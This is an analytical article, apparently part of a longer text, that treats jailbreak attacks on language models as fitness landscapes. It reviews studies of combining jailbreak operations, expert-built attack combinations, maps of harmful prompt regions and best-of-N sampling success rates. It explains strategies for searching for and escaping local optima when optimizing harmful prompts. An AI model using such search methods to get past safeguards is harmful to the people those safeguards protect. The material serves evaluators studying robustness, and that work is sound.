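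### Why a second peak requires reciprocal sign epistasis

In 2011 Poelwijk and colleagues proved that a landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) outline the argument in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign*. It assumes that no two neighbors have the same score.

Two peaks can exist only if there is reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere between them. Every route of single steps from one peak to the other has a lowest point. Let *v* be the highest of these lowest points. The versions just before and after *v* on its route both score higher than *v*. They differ in two features, so exactly one other version neighbors both. If that version scored higher than *v*, the route could go through it instead and its lowest point would be higher, which contradicts the choice of *v*. The alternative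 is therefore no better than *v*, and both lie below the two versions they connect. This is reciprocal sign epistasis because, from either high version, each change lowers the score by itself, but making both leads to the other high version.

In the invented table, the peaks are 100, at 0.10, and 111, at 0.60. The best route between them passes through 101, at 0.06, and the other passes through 110, at 0.03. Both intermediate points are lower than either peak.

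Saona and colleagues extend the result to any number of peaks, showing that a landscape with *n* peaks has at least *n* − 1 cases of reciprocal sign epistasis. The converse is false, because changing a third feature can open a path along which the score keeps rising. If version 101 in the table scored 0.12 instead of 0.06, version 100 would no longer be a peak, since adding the third feature would improve it. Adding the second feature would then raise the score again, leading to 111, the only remaining peak. The first two features would still show reciprocal sign epistasis when the third is absent. Srivastava and colleagues describe an extreme case, a landscape with very many features that has a single peak even though almost any randomly chosen pair of features shows reciprocal sign epistasis.

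Finding two changes that work only together doesn't show that step-by-step search would get trapped. To rule out trapping, an evaluator has to check every pair of features under every combination of the other features, which for ten features means 11,520 sets of four prompt versions.

The assumption about ties matters more for prompts than it might for genes. Imagine three features where version 000 has a harm probability of 0.5, version 111 has 0.9, and the model refuses the other six so consistently that they all score 0.01. Both 000 and 111 are peaks, but no pair of features shows sign epistasis. Adding the first feature lowers the score of 000 and raises the score of 011, but those two versions differ in two features. If a prompt has only one of those two, adding the first feature has no effect. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Ivankov and Zorin that covers such cases.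 With ties, a landscape with several peaks can lack ordinary sign epistasis, but reciprocal sign epistasis still appears if one treats several changes as a single step.

Measurement noise hides this situation, because the sampled scores for the six refusing versions would differ slightly by chance. In a truly flat region, about a third of all sets of four versions would appear to show reciprocal sign epistasis. The evaluator might conclude that the features interact in complex ways when the model is simply refusing all six versions.

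### The NK model: ruggedness with a dial

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model, which appeared earlier as a test case for correlation lengths, shows how interactions create peaks. The model has N sites, each in one of two states. Each site adds a random amount to the score, and that amount depends on its own state and the states of K other sites.

With K = 0, no site depends on any other, and there is one peak, which any uphill search reaches. With K = N − 1, every contribution depends on every site, so changing one site redraws them all, and neighboring strings have unrelated scores. Each string then has a 1/(N+1) chance of being a peak, the same as on a flat landscape with noisy scores. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) gives the expected number of peaks as 2ᴺ/(N+1). For N = 20, that is about 49,900 among 1,048,576 strings. Between these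 extremes, *Critical properties of complex fitness landscapes* (2010) reports a count of 679 peaks in a typical landscape with N = 20 and K = 4.

Even if we knew K for a language model, we couldn't work out the number of peaks from K alone. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, use a more direct measure of epistasis, γ, which is the correlation between the effect of a change in one version and the effect of the same change in a neighboring version. It equals 1 when effects are additive and 0 when scores are random. In the invented table it is 0.14.

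If scores follow a normal distribution and interactions are spread evenly over the features, the expected number of peaks depends only on γ and the number of features. For ten features, the expected number is about 3 when γ is 0.9, 27 when γ is 0.5 and 93 when γ is 0.

The number of peaks depends on how interactions are distributed among features. When features interact only within separate blocks, there are somewhat more peaks, because each block has its own peaks and these combine. When only a small subset of features interact and the rest are additive, there are far fewer peaks, even at the same γ. The second case seems more plausible for jailbreaks, because a few features may determine whether the model treats a request as harmful at all, while many others shift the result slightly up or down. Such a landscape could have strong interactions and still be easy to climb.

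Some evidence suggests that interactions are concentrated in ordinary prompts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) relies on the finding that only a small share of the 2ⁿ possible interactions among a prompt's n words markedly affects the output. It is unknown whether the same holds for harm probability. Ghafari and colleagues also assume a normal distribution, which poorly fits scores that are mostly near zero. Their formula is better used as a benchmark than as a forecast.

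### What happens when attackers combine two operations

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) report the largest study of interactions on a jailbreak objective. They took twelve operations that use a language model to rewrite a harmful request, and applied all 132 ordered pairs of different operations to 520 requests. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. A response counted as a success if one judge found it unsafe and another found that it served the original request.

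Most single operations had little effect. The average attack success rate across all single operations was 14.8% on GPT-3.5, 11.9% on DeepSeek and 7.0% on GPT-4, and one operation, which reached between 47% and 70%, accounted for much of these averages.

A pair counted as successful if traces of both operations survived in the final prompt and the pair's ASR exceeded that of each operation alone. Only 5–14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) succeeded, depending on the model, and no pair succeeded on all three models.

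The order of operations mattered a great deal. After some operations, the second could rarely be applied without erasing the first change, and many of these pairs preserved both changes in none of the 520 requests. The strongest single operation improved the results of weaker ones when applied second, but the pair still did worse than the strongest operation alone. Applying the strongest operation first was generally even worse.

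These order effects distinguish prompts from genotypes, because a genotype with two mutations is the same whichever arose first and so has one value of *f*(11). Applying two rewriting operations in different orders produces different prompts, which gives two possible values of *f*(11) in the formula for ε. One can treat the two orders as separate landscapes or define features by what the final prompt contains, but these approaches will give different values of ε.

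Bugnot and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the operations in simple combinations mostly interfere with each other and that the models are fairly resilient to such combinations. Their test doesn't establish the interference, because a pair can beat its better component without positive epistasis. Suppose unmodified requests never succeed, one operation succeeds 10% of the time, another 8%, and the pair 12%. The pair beats the better component, but adding the separate effects would give 18%, so ε is −0.06. A pair with positive epistasis can also fail the test. If unmodified requests succeed 5% of the time, and one operation raises this to 10% while another lowers it to zero, the additive prediction is 5%. A pair that succeeds 8% of the time then has an ε of +0.03 but doesn't beat the better component.

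An attacker can still use the test to decide whether the second operation is worth adding. Calculating ε would also require the ASR of the unmodified requests, which Bugnot and colleagues don't report. It was probably low, since two of the operations had an ASR of 0.4% or less on every model. But other evaluations show that we can't assume it was zero. In the MLCommons benchmark by Maple and colleagues, the share of unsafe responses to unmodified requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the share for sexual content fell to 17.67%.

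The comparison also covers different requests for single operations and pairs. The ASR of a single operation is calculated over all 520 requests, while the ASR of a pair is calculated only over those where both changes survived, which might be easier or harder than the rest. For DeepSeek, the median pair preserved both changes in only 134 cases. A pair that succeeded on 20% of these would have a higher ASR than a single operation at 15%, but it would have only 27 successes against 78, not counting any successes from prompts that lost one of the changes. Comparing the pair with each operation on the same 134 requests would remove the problem.

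The samples are also small enough for some pairs to beat both their components by chance. If a pair and its two components all had a true success rate of 10%, the pair would beat both in about 40% of experiments with 134 requests for the pair and 520 for each component. The study didn't test for significance, and a pair would rarely pass by chance on three models. Noise may therefore partly explain why no pair helped on every model, though the large differences in how models respond to single operations suggest that much of the variation is real.

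The filter, by contrast, lowers the share of pairs that passed. Bugnot and colleagues excluded pairs with fewer surviving cases than the median, so about half of the 132 pairs could not pass. Among the remaining pairs, the share was closer to 10–28%.

All three models are several generations old, and they were chosen for the study because they were neither too easy nor too hard to jailbreak. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence about current models. The finding that interactions depend on the model is more likely to still hold, because later work using a different method also suggests it.

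### Expert and random combinations on 2026 models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organization FAR.AI tested much larger combinations on recent models. They collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and drew 1,000 of these at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks models to find their weaknesses, assembled another 500 by hand. The requests concerned cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains.

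| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per combination tried, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random choice on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. This gap would appear even if components didn't interact, so it doesn't establish that there are strong synergies only an expert would know. The expert consistently included components with a good record and left out those expected to fail. On a landscape that is perfectly additive in log odds, five such components that each double the odds of success raise the probability of harm from 5% to 63%. The 75% threshold then exaggerates the contrast, because a moderate rise in the average can push a large share of combinations over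 it.

The report's measure of each component's contribution, "marginal lift", doesn't settle whether components interact either. It is the success rate of random combinations that include a component minus the rate of those that don't. This averages over everything else in the prompt, so a component that helps in half of all settings and hurts equally in the other half would have a lift near zero. The lift of some components did vary between models and domains, which is consistent with Bugnot and colleagues' point that what works on one model may not work on another.

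Of the 67 components, 21 can be switched on or off independently, and the random combinations vary them that way. From the existing results, one could estimate ε for each of the 210 pairs these 21 components form.

For the two vulnerable models, Timm and colleagues also compared the average success rates of the two approaches across ten combinations of model and domain, and found a rank correlation of 0.93. They conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed and did not find new ones. This conclusion is reasonable for domains, because a model that was weak on one kind of request was weak under both approaches. But ten averages can't show whether the same combinations of components made the attacks succeed in both.

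Both sets of counts are probably too low, because human reviewers found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. At that rate, a combination that worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73%, narrowly missing the threshold.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are impressive, particularly against the expert's combinations, but they don't rule out universal jailbreaks. With none in 1,000 random draws, the 95% interval still extends to about 0.4%, or 400,000 of the 100 million combinations. The study also excluded any search that adapts to the model's responses. If universal jailbreaks exist but all depend on rare interactions, the study would get the same result.

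### Reporting success across variants

If success depends on how the parts of an attack combine, the attack success rate (ASR) for one configuration describes a single point in the landscape. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue that evaluators should report the results of every configuration they tried and two summaries. The first is the gap between the best and the mean ASR, divided by the best. It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. The second is union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds.

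They tested two attacks with adjustable settings on 100 harmful requests. One attack, in which a second model rewrites the prompt over several rounds, had nine configurations. The other, which encodes the request, had 36.

| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
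| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

Epistasis can also be calculated from a grid of results like this. In one set of four configurations on Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR is 6% with neither of two settings changed, 5% and 1% with only one changed, and 17% with both changed. The epistasis is +17 points, with a standard error of roughly 5. This would be reciprocal sign epistasis if each change lowers the ASR by itself, but the drop from 6% to 5% is a single request, so the sign of that effect is unknown. Choosing this set because it contains the highest score in the grid also inflates the estimate. The same four configurations give +10 points on Mistral-7B and −2 on Qwen3-0.6B, neither clearly different from zero.

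There is good reason to report the whole distribution. A defender who blocks the best configuration on Llama-3.1-8B has dealt with at most 17 of the 43 requests that some configuration unlocks, and a reader who sees only that configuration's 17% success rate would not know that the typical configuration almost never works. Reporting the distribution also takes little extra work, because researchers usually run many configurations before choosing one to report.

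Union coverage is hard to interpret because trying nine or 36 configurations also means making more attempts. Models sample their answers, so repeating a single configuration would also succeed on some new requests. With one round of rewriting, the three versions of the first attack succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests on Mistral-7B, and at least one succeeded on 48%. Three independent attempts with those success rates would cover 49%. The versions may well have different strengths, as Maple, Kumar and Tapwal believe, but coverage alone doesn't show whether the gain comes from those differences or from the extra attempts. An evaluator can test this by running the best configuration as many times as there are configurations and reporting the combined coverage of those runs next to the union coverage.

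## Local optima, basins and connected harmful regions

Reciprocal sign epistasis makes multiple local optima possible, but how often a search gets stuck depends on how many there are, how many starting prompts lead to each, and how hard each is to escape.

Two of the eight versions in the invented table, 100 and 111, are local optima, so the density of local optima is 25%. Steepest ascent checks every neighbor and moves to the best one. From 000 it goes to 100 and stops, at a harm probability of 0.10. But three of the six direct paths from 000 to 111 rise at every step, and a less greedy search could follow one of them. In *Local Optima Networks*, Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014) contrast steepest ascent with first-improvement search, which picks a neighbor at random and moves there if the score is higher.

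| Starting version | Steepest ascent ends at | Chance that first-improvement search ends at 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 100 | 58% |
| 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 010 | 111 | 100% |
| 001 | 111 | 75% |
| 110 | 111 | 67% |
| 101 | 111 | 50% |
| 011 | 111 | 100% |
| 111 | 111 | 100% |

A basin of attraction therefore depends on the search as well as the landscape. Under steepest ascent, the basin of 100 has two versions and the basin of 111 has six. Under first-improvement search, half the versions can lead to either optimum. For random searches like this, *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* (Verel, Ochoa and Tomassini, 2011) defines a basin's size as the sum, over all starting points, of the probability that the search ends at that optimum. This gives sizes of 2.5 for 100 and 5.5 for 111.

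### Counting optima and basins from a sample

If a prompt varies in only a few features, an evaluator can score every version and count the local optima. Otherwise, the simplest method is to sample prompts at random and measure the share that score at least as high as all their neighbors. Alyahya and Rowe, in *Simple Random Sampling Estimation of the Number of Local Optima*, found that this method takes little computation, is unbiased, and is accurate unless the share is extremely small.

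The fraction of strings that are local optima can be very small on smooth landscapes. Ochoa and colleagues counted every optimum in NK landscapes with 18 sites, which have 262,144 strings. They found an average of 43 optima (0.016% of strings) when each site depended on two others, and 13,801 (5.3%) when each site depended on all the others. A random sample of 1,000 strings from the smoother landscapes would contain no optimum about 85% of the time.

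Free-form prompts add a second difficulty, because five million possible token swaps are too many to check. If none of 300 randomly chosen swaps improves a prompt, the share that would improve it is probably below 1%, but that could still be as many as 50,000 swaps. An evaluator can therefore report that a prompt is hard to improve by random swaps, but not that it is a local optimum.

Another way to estimate the number of local optima is to run a local search from many random starts and count how often two runs end at the same optimum. *Estimating the Number of Local Optima in Multimodal Pseudo-Boolean Functions* describes its version as the birthday paradox in reverse, where the sooner two people in a room share a birthday, the fewer days the year probably has. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. If both runs end at the same optimum in 19 of those pairs, the chance of a match is about 10%, as it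 would be with ten basins of equal size. The method underestimates the number of optima when basins differ in size. In the invented table under steepest ascent, two random starts share an endpoint 62.5% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1.6 optima when there are two.

Estimates of the number of local optima can also help in choosing a neighbor rule, according to *An Evaluation of Methods for Estimating the Number of Local Optima*. An attacker would prefer a way of changing prompts that creates few optima, so an evaluator who tests only one rule may overstate how often attackers get stuck.

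The same runs measure basin size, which may matter more to a defender than the number of optima. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that an optimum with a small basin rarely traps a search. *Local Optima Networks of the Quadratic Assignment Problem* (2011) explains that the fraction of starting points in the best optimum's basin is the chance that a climb from a random start finds that optimum. With 200 runs, the standard error of the estimated fraction is at most 3.5 percentage points. The evaluator has to define a random start, because a basin that attracts most random combinations of features may attract almost none of the requests that people type.

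Ochoa and colleagues found that higher peaks had larger basins in their NK landscapes, with a rank correlation above 0.8. If harm probability behaved the same way, step-by-step search would tend to find the prompts most likely to elicit harmful output first. Nobody appears to have tested this on a jailbreak objective.

They also found that less than 1% of a typical basin was interior, meaning that almost every string in it had a neighbor in a different basin. So a defender could not fence off a basin as a single compact region. Similarly, high-dimensional basins in dynamical systems can resemble the tentacles of an octopus, according to the Santa Fe Institute.

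### Plateaus and accessible paths

Many versions of a prompt may have the same score, especially if the model refuses all of them. A plateau is a connected set of prompts with equal scores. Verel and colleagues call this a neutral network, a term from biology, where a population can drift through many genotypes without gaining or losing fitness.

Plateaus make the number of local optima depend heavily on the definition. In the earlier example with ten features, a request had a harm probability of 0.9 if at least eight features were present and 0.01 otherwise. If a local optimum is a version with no higher-scoring neighbor, then 904 of the 1,024 versions qualify, including 848 that the model almost always refuses. If it has to score higher than every neighbor, none qualify. A third definition counts a whole plateau as one optimum if every step off it lowers the score. Under that definition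 there is exactly one optimum, made up of the 56 harmful versions.

The third definition is the most useful for prompts, because it counts only places where a search that accepts equal scores would get trapped. In *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring*, Gasse, Heinen and colleagues (2026) use this definition to classify landscapes, and warn that a landscape without traps can still take very long to search. For instance, in the ten-feature example, a search that starts with no features and changes one at random at each step, accepting equal scores, needs about 51 steps on average to reach a harmful version, while drawing versions at random takes about 18 attempts.

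An accessible path is usually one on which every step raises the score. Gasse and colleagues also allow steps that leave the score unchanged, and call the result a positive path. In the ten-feature example, all 3,628,800 orders of adding the features are positive paths, but none raises the score at every step.

A count of strictly rising paths needs a benchmark. If we kept the lowest and highest scores of the invented table in place and shuffled the other six, three of the six direct paths would rise on average, the same number as in the table. With ten features, the average would be only ten of the 3.6 million direct paths. An evaluator who has scored all 1,024 versions can count the rising paths exactly by adding up, for each version, the numbers of rising paths that lead to its lower-scoring predecessors. If there are too many features to score every version, the evaluator can test a random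 sample of the orders in which features can be changed between two chosen prompts, but a small sample would probably miss paths this rare.

Sampling noise can hide a slope as well as create false peaks. Suppose two neighboring versions of a prompt elicit unsafe answers with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%. With 100 completions each, both will show zero unsafe answers in about 55% of experiments, and the evaluator will record a plateau where the risk rises fivefold. A larger sample could reveal the difference.

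Even among ordinary prompts, it is unclear whether the good ones are separate peaks. *SAGE* infers that there are many good local optima, partly because choosing a prompt's worked examples at random has outperformed elaborate ways of optimizing its instructions. But that result would also fit a single large plateau of good prompts. One could test for a plateau by looking for a series of small changes that turns one good prompt into another while keeping the score high. Similarly, a series that keeps the probability of harm above a threshold could show that two jailbreaks belong to one harmful region. Failing to find such a series proves little, since the search may have missed one.

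### How hard it is to leave a local optimum

A local optimum stops a search only if every step must be an improvement. Iterated local search avoids this by making a few random changes when it gets stuck and then climbing again. In the invented table, randomly changing one feature of 100 gives 000, 110 or 101. Steepest ascent leads from 000 back to 100, but from 110 or 101 it leads to 111, so a single random change escapes the local optimum two-thirds of the time.

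A local optima network records this for a whole landscape. Each optimum is a node, and a link from one to another gives the chance that a small random change followed by a climb leads there. Keeping only the links that lead to higher optima sorts the optima into groups called funnels. *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (Tanaka, Takadama and Sato, 2026) defines a funnel as the set of optima that lead to the same final optimum when the search always follows the most likely link. The invented table has two optima but one funnel, because the only upward link goes from 100 to 111. A landscape with thousands of optima in one funnel could be easier to search than one with ten optima in several funnels.

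Whether a search gets trapped in a funnel also depends on which solutions it keeps. Tanaka and colleagues added a second, unrelated score to NK landscapes and allowed moves that improved either score. Sets of acceptable solutions then connected funnels that had been separate, and their search found the best solution more often than iterated local search did. An attacker who optimizes prompts for more than one property may similarly get past points where a search for harm alone would stop.

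Early studies of local optima networks scored every candidate, which limited them to about 18 sites. For prompts, an evaluator could instead run many chains of random changes and climbs, and record which optima they visit. This would find links between optima without mapping their full basins.

In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied code that a language model writes and revises. Code has no natural rule for which programs are neighbors, so they simply linked each program to those the model had derived from it. Each run had up to 2,000 programs, and they describe the resulting landscapes as rugged, with many local optima. But the programs had only two to five links each on average. A program with two links would outscore both neighbors a third of the time even if scores were random, so many of the apparent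 optima may be programs whose better neighbors the search never generated. A network built from a jailbreak search would have the same problem.

### A map of harmful regions on real models

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to mapping harmful regions. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on two traits, how indirectly the prompt makes its request and how much authority it invokes. The two scores placed the prompt in one cell of a 25 × 25 grid.

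They then used an archive search, which keeps the highest-scoring prompt for each cell. It started with 100 varied prompts covering ten categories of harm. Over 15,000 queries, it repeatedly took a prompt from the archive, rewrote it and sent the new version to the target model. The new version replaced the prompt in its cell if it scored higher.

The score, called alignment deviation, runs from 0 to 1. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, gave each response a safe or unsafe verdict and a confidence score in every category, and the category with the highest result determined the alignment deviation. Unlike harm probability, which measures how often a prompt produces unsafe responses, alignment deviation rates an individual response.

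| Model | Cells filled, of 625 | Filled cells above 0.5 | Possible share of all cells above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (93.9%) | 59–96% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64.3%) | 23–87% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 (0%) | 0–28% |

The ranges in the last column run from counting every unfilled cell as safe to counting every one as unsafe. They are wide because the search left between 28% and 64% of the grid empty. Munshi and colleagues describe one part of the GPT-OSS-20B map as "largely unexplored or safe", but an unexplored region has not been shown to be safe. Another search in the same paper filled 395 cells on that model, so at least 168 of the empty cells were reachable.

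Munshi and colleagues call connected areas above 0.5 "attraction basins" and argue that varied prompts converge on similar failures there. By the definitions used here, these areas are candidate harmful regions, not basins of attraction. Finding basins would require running a local search from many starting prompts and recording where each run ended. The archive search did not do this. It is good at avoiding local optima because it can keep a mediocre prompt in its own cell and later derive a better one from it.

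Even the regions are uncertain, because prompts in neighboring cells may share no wording and ask for different things. If a model's only weakness were that it answered one of the 100 starting requests however someone framed it, rewriting that request could still fill the whole map with high scores.

The search log might contain more evidence about local structure than the map does. Each of the 15,000 rewrites links a prompt to the one it came from. If Munshi and colleagues kept these links, they could estimate how often one rewrite raises the score, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, and how often it moves the score across the threshold.

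### Keeping the worst prompt makes regions look larger

Each cell shows the highest-scoring prompt that the search found there, so a cell that received many attempts is likely to look dangerous even if most prompts in it are harmless. A nearly solid block of high scores therefore doesn't establish that most prompts in the block are dangerous. On Llama-3-8B, the search made 15,000 queries, or about 38 per filled cell. If every prompt had the same 7% chance of scoring above 0.5, about 94% of cells would still end up above that threshold. On GPT-OSS-20B, with about 66 queries per filled cell, a chance of about 1.5% would be enough to produce the observed 64%. The 7% and 1.5% figures are not estimates of the true rates, because the search spread its queries unevenly and built on its earlier successes.

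Chance variation between responses adds to this effect. The search scored each prompt on one response sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so a prompt that rarely elicits harm could take over a cell after one unusually harmful response and stay there. Sampling new responses to the final prompts would show how many keep their scores, and reporting the average score of all prompts tried in each cell would separate dangerous areas from heavily searched ones.

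A map with fewer dimensions can also change the shape of a region, as the invented table shows. Suppose we drop the third feature and keep the higher of the two scores in each cell. The four cells then score 0.04 (neither of the first two features), 0.10 (the first only), 0.20 (the second only) and 0.60 (both). At a threshold of 0.15, half the cells on the map are harmful, compared with a quarter of the versions in the full table. At 0.08, the full table has two separate regions but the map has only one. The local optimum at 100 also disappears, since its cell now borders the one that scores 0.60.

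A map can also split regions, because changing a few words may move a prompt across many cells. Two jailbreaks that are one step apart could then appear at opposite ends of the grid. Intuition is also unreliable about how scattered harmful prompts are in a space this large. If only one in a million 50-token prompts were harmful, and these were scattered at random, each would still have five harmful neighbors on average, because each prompt has five million neighbors. That would be enough to connect nearly all the harmful prompts into a single region.

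Munshi and colleagues also found bands on all three maps where scores change abruptly at particular levels of authority. They think models may recognize authority in discrete steps. Another possibility is that the model scoring the prompts gave certain round numbers more often. Fewer of the prompts tried would then land in the rows between those numbers, so the highest scores in those rows would tend to be lower. Counting the prompts tried in each row would test this.

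### The share of harmful cells depends on the search

Munshi and colleagues ran four other kinds of search with the same budget and placed the resulting prompts on the same grid. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Search | Llama-3-8B: filled cells | Above 0.5 | GPT-OSS-20B: filled cells | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive search | 394 | 370 (94%) | 227 | 146 (64%) |
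| Repeated rewriting | 384 | 291 (76%) | 395 | 73 (18%) |
| Tree search over rewrites | 261 | 255 (98%) | 160 | 68 (43%) |
| Random prompts | 33 | 30 (91%) | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Token search | 45 | 173 (impossible) | 217 | 0 (0%) |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the share of harmful cells ranges from 0% to 64.3% depending on the search, although the model and the grid are the same. Munshi and colleagues take the archive search's higher share as a sign that it finds the more informative areas. They may be right, but the share still depends on the search as well as the model. The number of harmful cells is safer to compare, since each one at least records a prompt that scored above 0.5. The entry for token search on Llama-3-8B must contain an error, because it lists 173 harmful cells but only 45 filled cells.

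### GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of exactly 0.50

No prompt from the archive search, repeated rewriting or tree search scored above 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini. Munshi and colleagues attribute this to stronger alignment, but the exact value may come from how they combined the judges' outputs. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence score, but they don't explain how these become a single number. If the score is an average of verdict and confidence, a response that neither judge votes unsafe can't score above 0.50, however high the confidence scores are. This is an inference, but one comparison run supports it. Token search on GPT-OSS-20B also peaked at 0.5, even though every other search on that model reached at least 0.97.

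The result would still be good news about GPT-5-Mini. With such an average, a score above 0.5 requires at least one unsafe vote, so the judges must have cast few or none. However, the average score of 0.47 would imply an average confidence score of about 0.94 for responses that the judges considered safe, so it would no longer indicate moderately bad behavior. Scores that high make little sense if they measure confidence that the response is harmful. Perhaps the judges were reporting confidence in their "safe" verdicts, and 0.47 is what an ordinary refusal scores, but then it is hard to explain why some cells on GPT-OSS-20B scored close to zero. Publishing the votes and the confidence scores separately would resolve the question.

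### Comparing the models

The three maps differ greatly, but almost any difference between the models could be the reason. The models vary in size, architecture and training data as well as safety training, and anyone can run two of them, while the third is available only through OpenAI's service. The search also used a language model to write some of its rewrites. If that model refused to write some of the more dangerous prompts, all three maps would understate the harm.

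Extending the comparison to more models would require keeping the search budget the same, because the share of harmful cells grows with the number of prompts tried in each. In the earlier calculation with a 7% chance per prompt, cutting attempts per cell from 38 to eight would lower the share of harmful cells from 94% to 44% without any change in the model.

The maps also don't show whether two models share a weakness, because the same cell can hold a different prompt for each model. Researchers could test this by sending every prompt from every archive to all the models.

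A controlled test of safety training would compare one model before and after that training. The evaluator would score the same prompts on both versions, with several completions per prompt, to see whether known harmful regions had shrunk. Repeating the search on each version with the same budget would show whether new regions had appeared.

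## How often random variation produces unsafe output

Most of the search methods that Munshi and colleagues compared choose new prompts based on earlier successes, so the share of harmful prompts they find depends on the path of the search as well as on the model. Independent sampling avoids this problem because the evaluator chooses a way of varying a request, such as random spelling changes, and draws variations without regard to earlier results. The average probability of harm across these variations, *q*, measures how common harm is around the request.

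If one draw produces unsafe output with probability *q*, then N independent draws all produce safe output with probability (1 − *q*)^N. The chance that at least one is unsafe is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^N

Attackers exploit random variation through best-of-N sampling. They draw N independent variations of a request and need only one to work. (N is the number of draws here, not the number of sites as in the NK model.) *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each draw has a 1% chance of working, so the chance that at least one of 90 draws works is about 60%.

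In the invented table of eight versions, *q* is 13.75% if every version is equally likely, so ten draws produce at least one harmful output 77% of the time. Shuffling the eight scores among the versions would change neither number, even if it removed every rising path to the most harmful version. Independent draws can't get stuck at a local optimum, so they measure how common harm is without relying on rising paths. But because *q* doesn't depend on how the scores are arranged, it can't be used to tell whether the harmful versions are connected.

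Sampling can show how unequal the versions are, though. If we instead pick one version at random and sample ten completions of it, the chance of at least one unsafe completion is only 52%, compared with 77%. The two chances would be equal if all eight versions had the same harm probability.

A harmful request can get a harmful answer without being reworded if it is repeated often enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five open models on 313 unmodified harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

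Drawing more samples also increases the chance that a judge's mistake is counted as a success. A judge that wrongly flags one safe completion in 10,000 would record a success on 63% of requests after 10,000 draws each, even if every completion was safe. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unmodified requests from Llama 2-7B, an older Meta model. The attack success rate was 100% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 50% when another language model judged the answers.

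### Why success grows slowly across many requests

The formula describes one request, but an ASR averages over many requests, which can have very different values of *q*. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 5,694 prompts. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of answers were unsafe, and 771 prompts had at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, the share of unsafe answers was almost the same (7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one roughly doubled to 1,554. If every prompt had the same 7.5% chance of producing an unsafe answer each time, about 1,800 prompts would have produced one in the smaller run and practically all of them in the larger one.

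An invented set of three requests shows what such differences do to the average.

| Draws per request | Success at *q* = 10% | Success at *q* = 1% | Success at *q* = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | over 99.99% |

Success on each request climbs quickly once N reaches about 1/*q*, but this happens at a different N for each of the three requests. The average success rate therefore rises slowly, by about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in draws, until even the hardest request succeeds. If all three requests had the average *q* of 3.7%, at least one of 100 draws would succeed 98% of the time.

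With many requests, this slow rise can follow a power law. The requests that have produced no unsafe output after N draws are mostly those with a *q* below about 1/N. If the share of requests with a *q* below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*^*a*, the share with no unsafe output after N draws is proportional to N^(−*a*). With *a* = 0.3, for instance, ten times as many draws would halve that share.

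Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved this relationship and, under mild conditions, its converse, that a power law in N requires this pattern among the hardest requests. They checked it on existing jailbreak data for 159 requests. For each request, the shortfall from certain success fell exponentially with N, while the average shortfall across requests followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an average shortfall that fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request had produced unsafe output within the sampling budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

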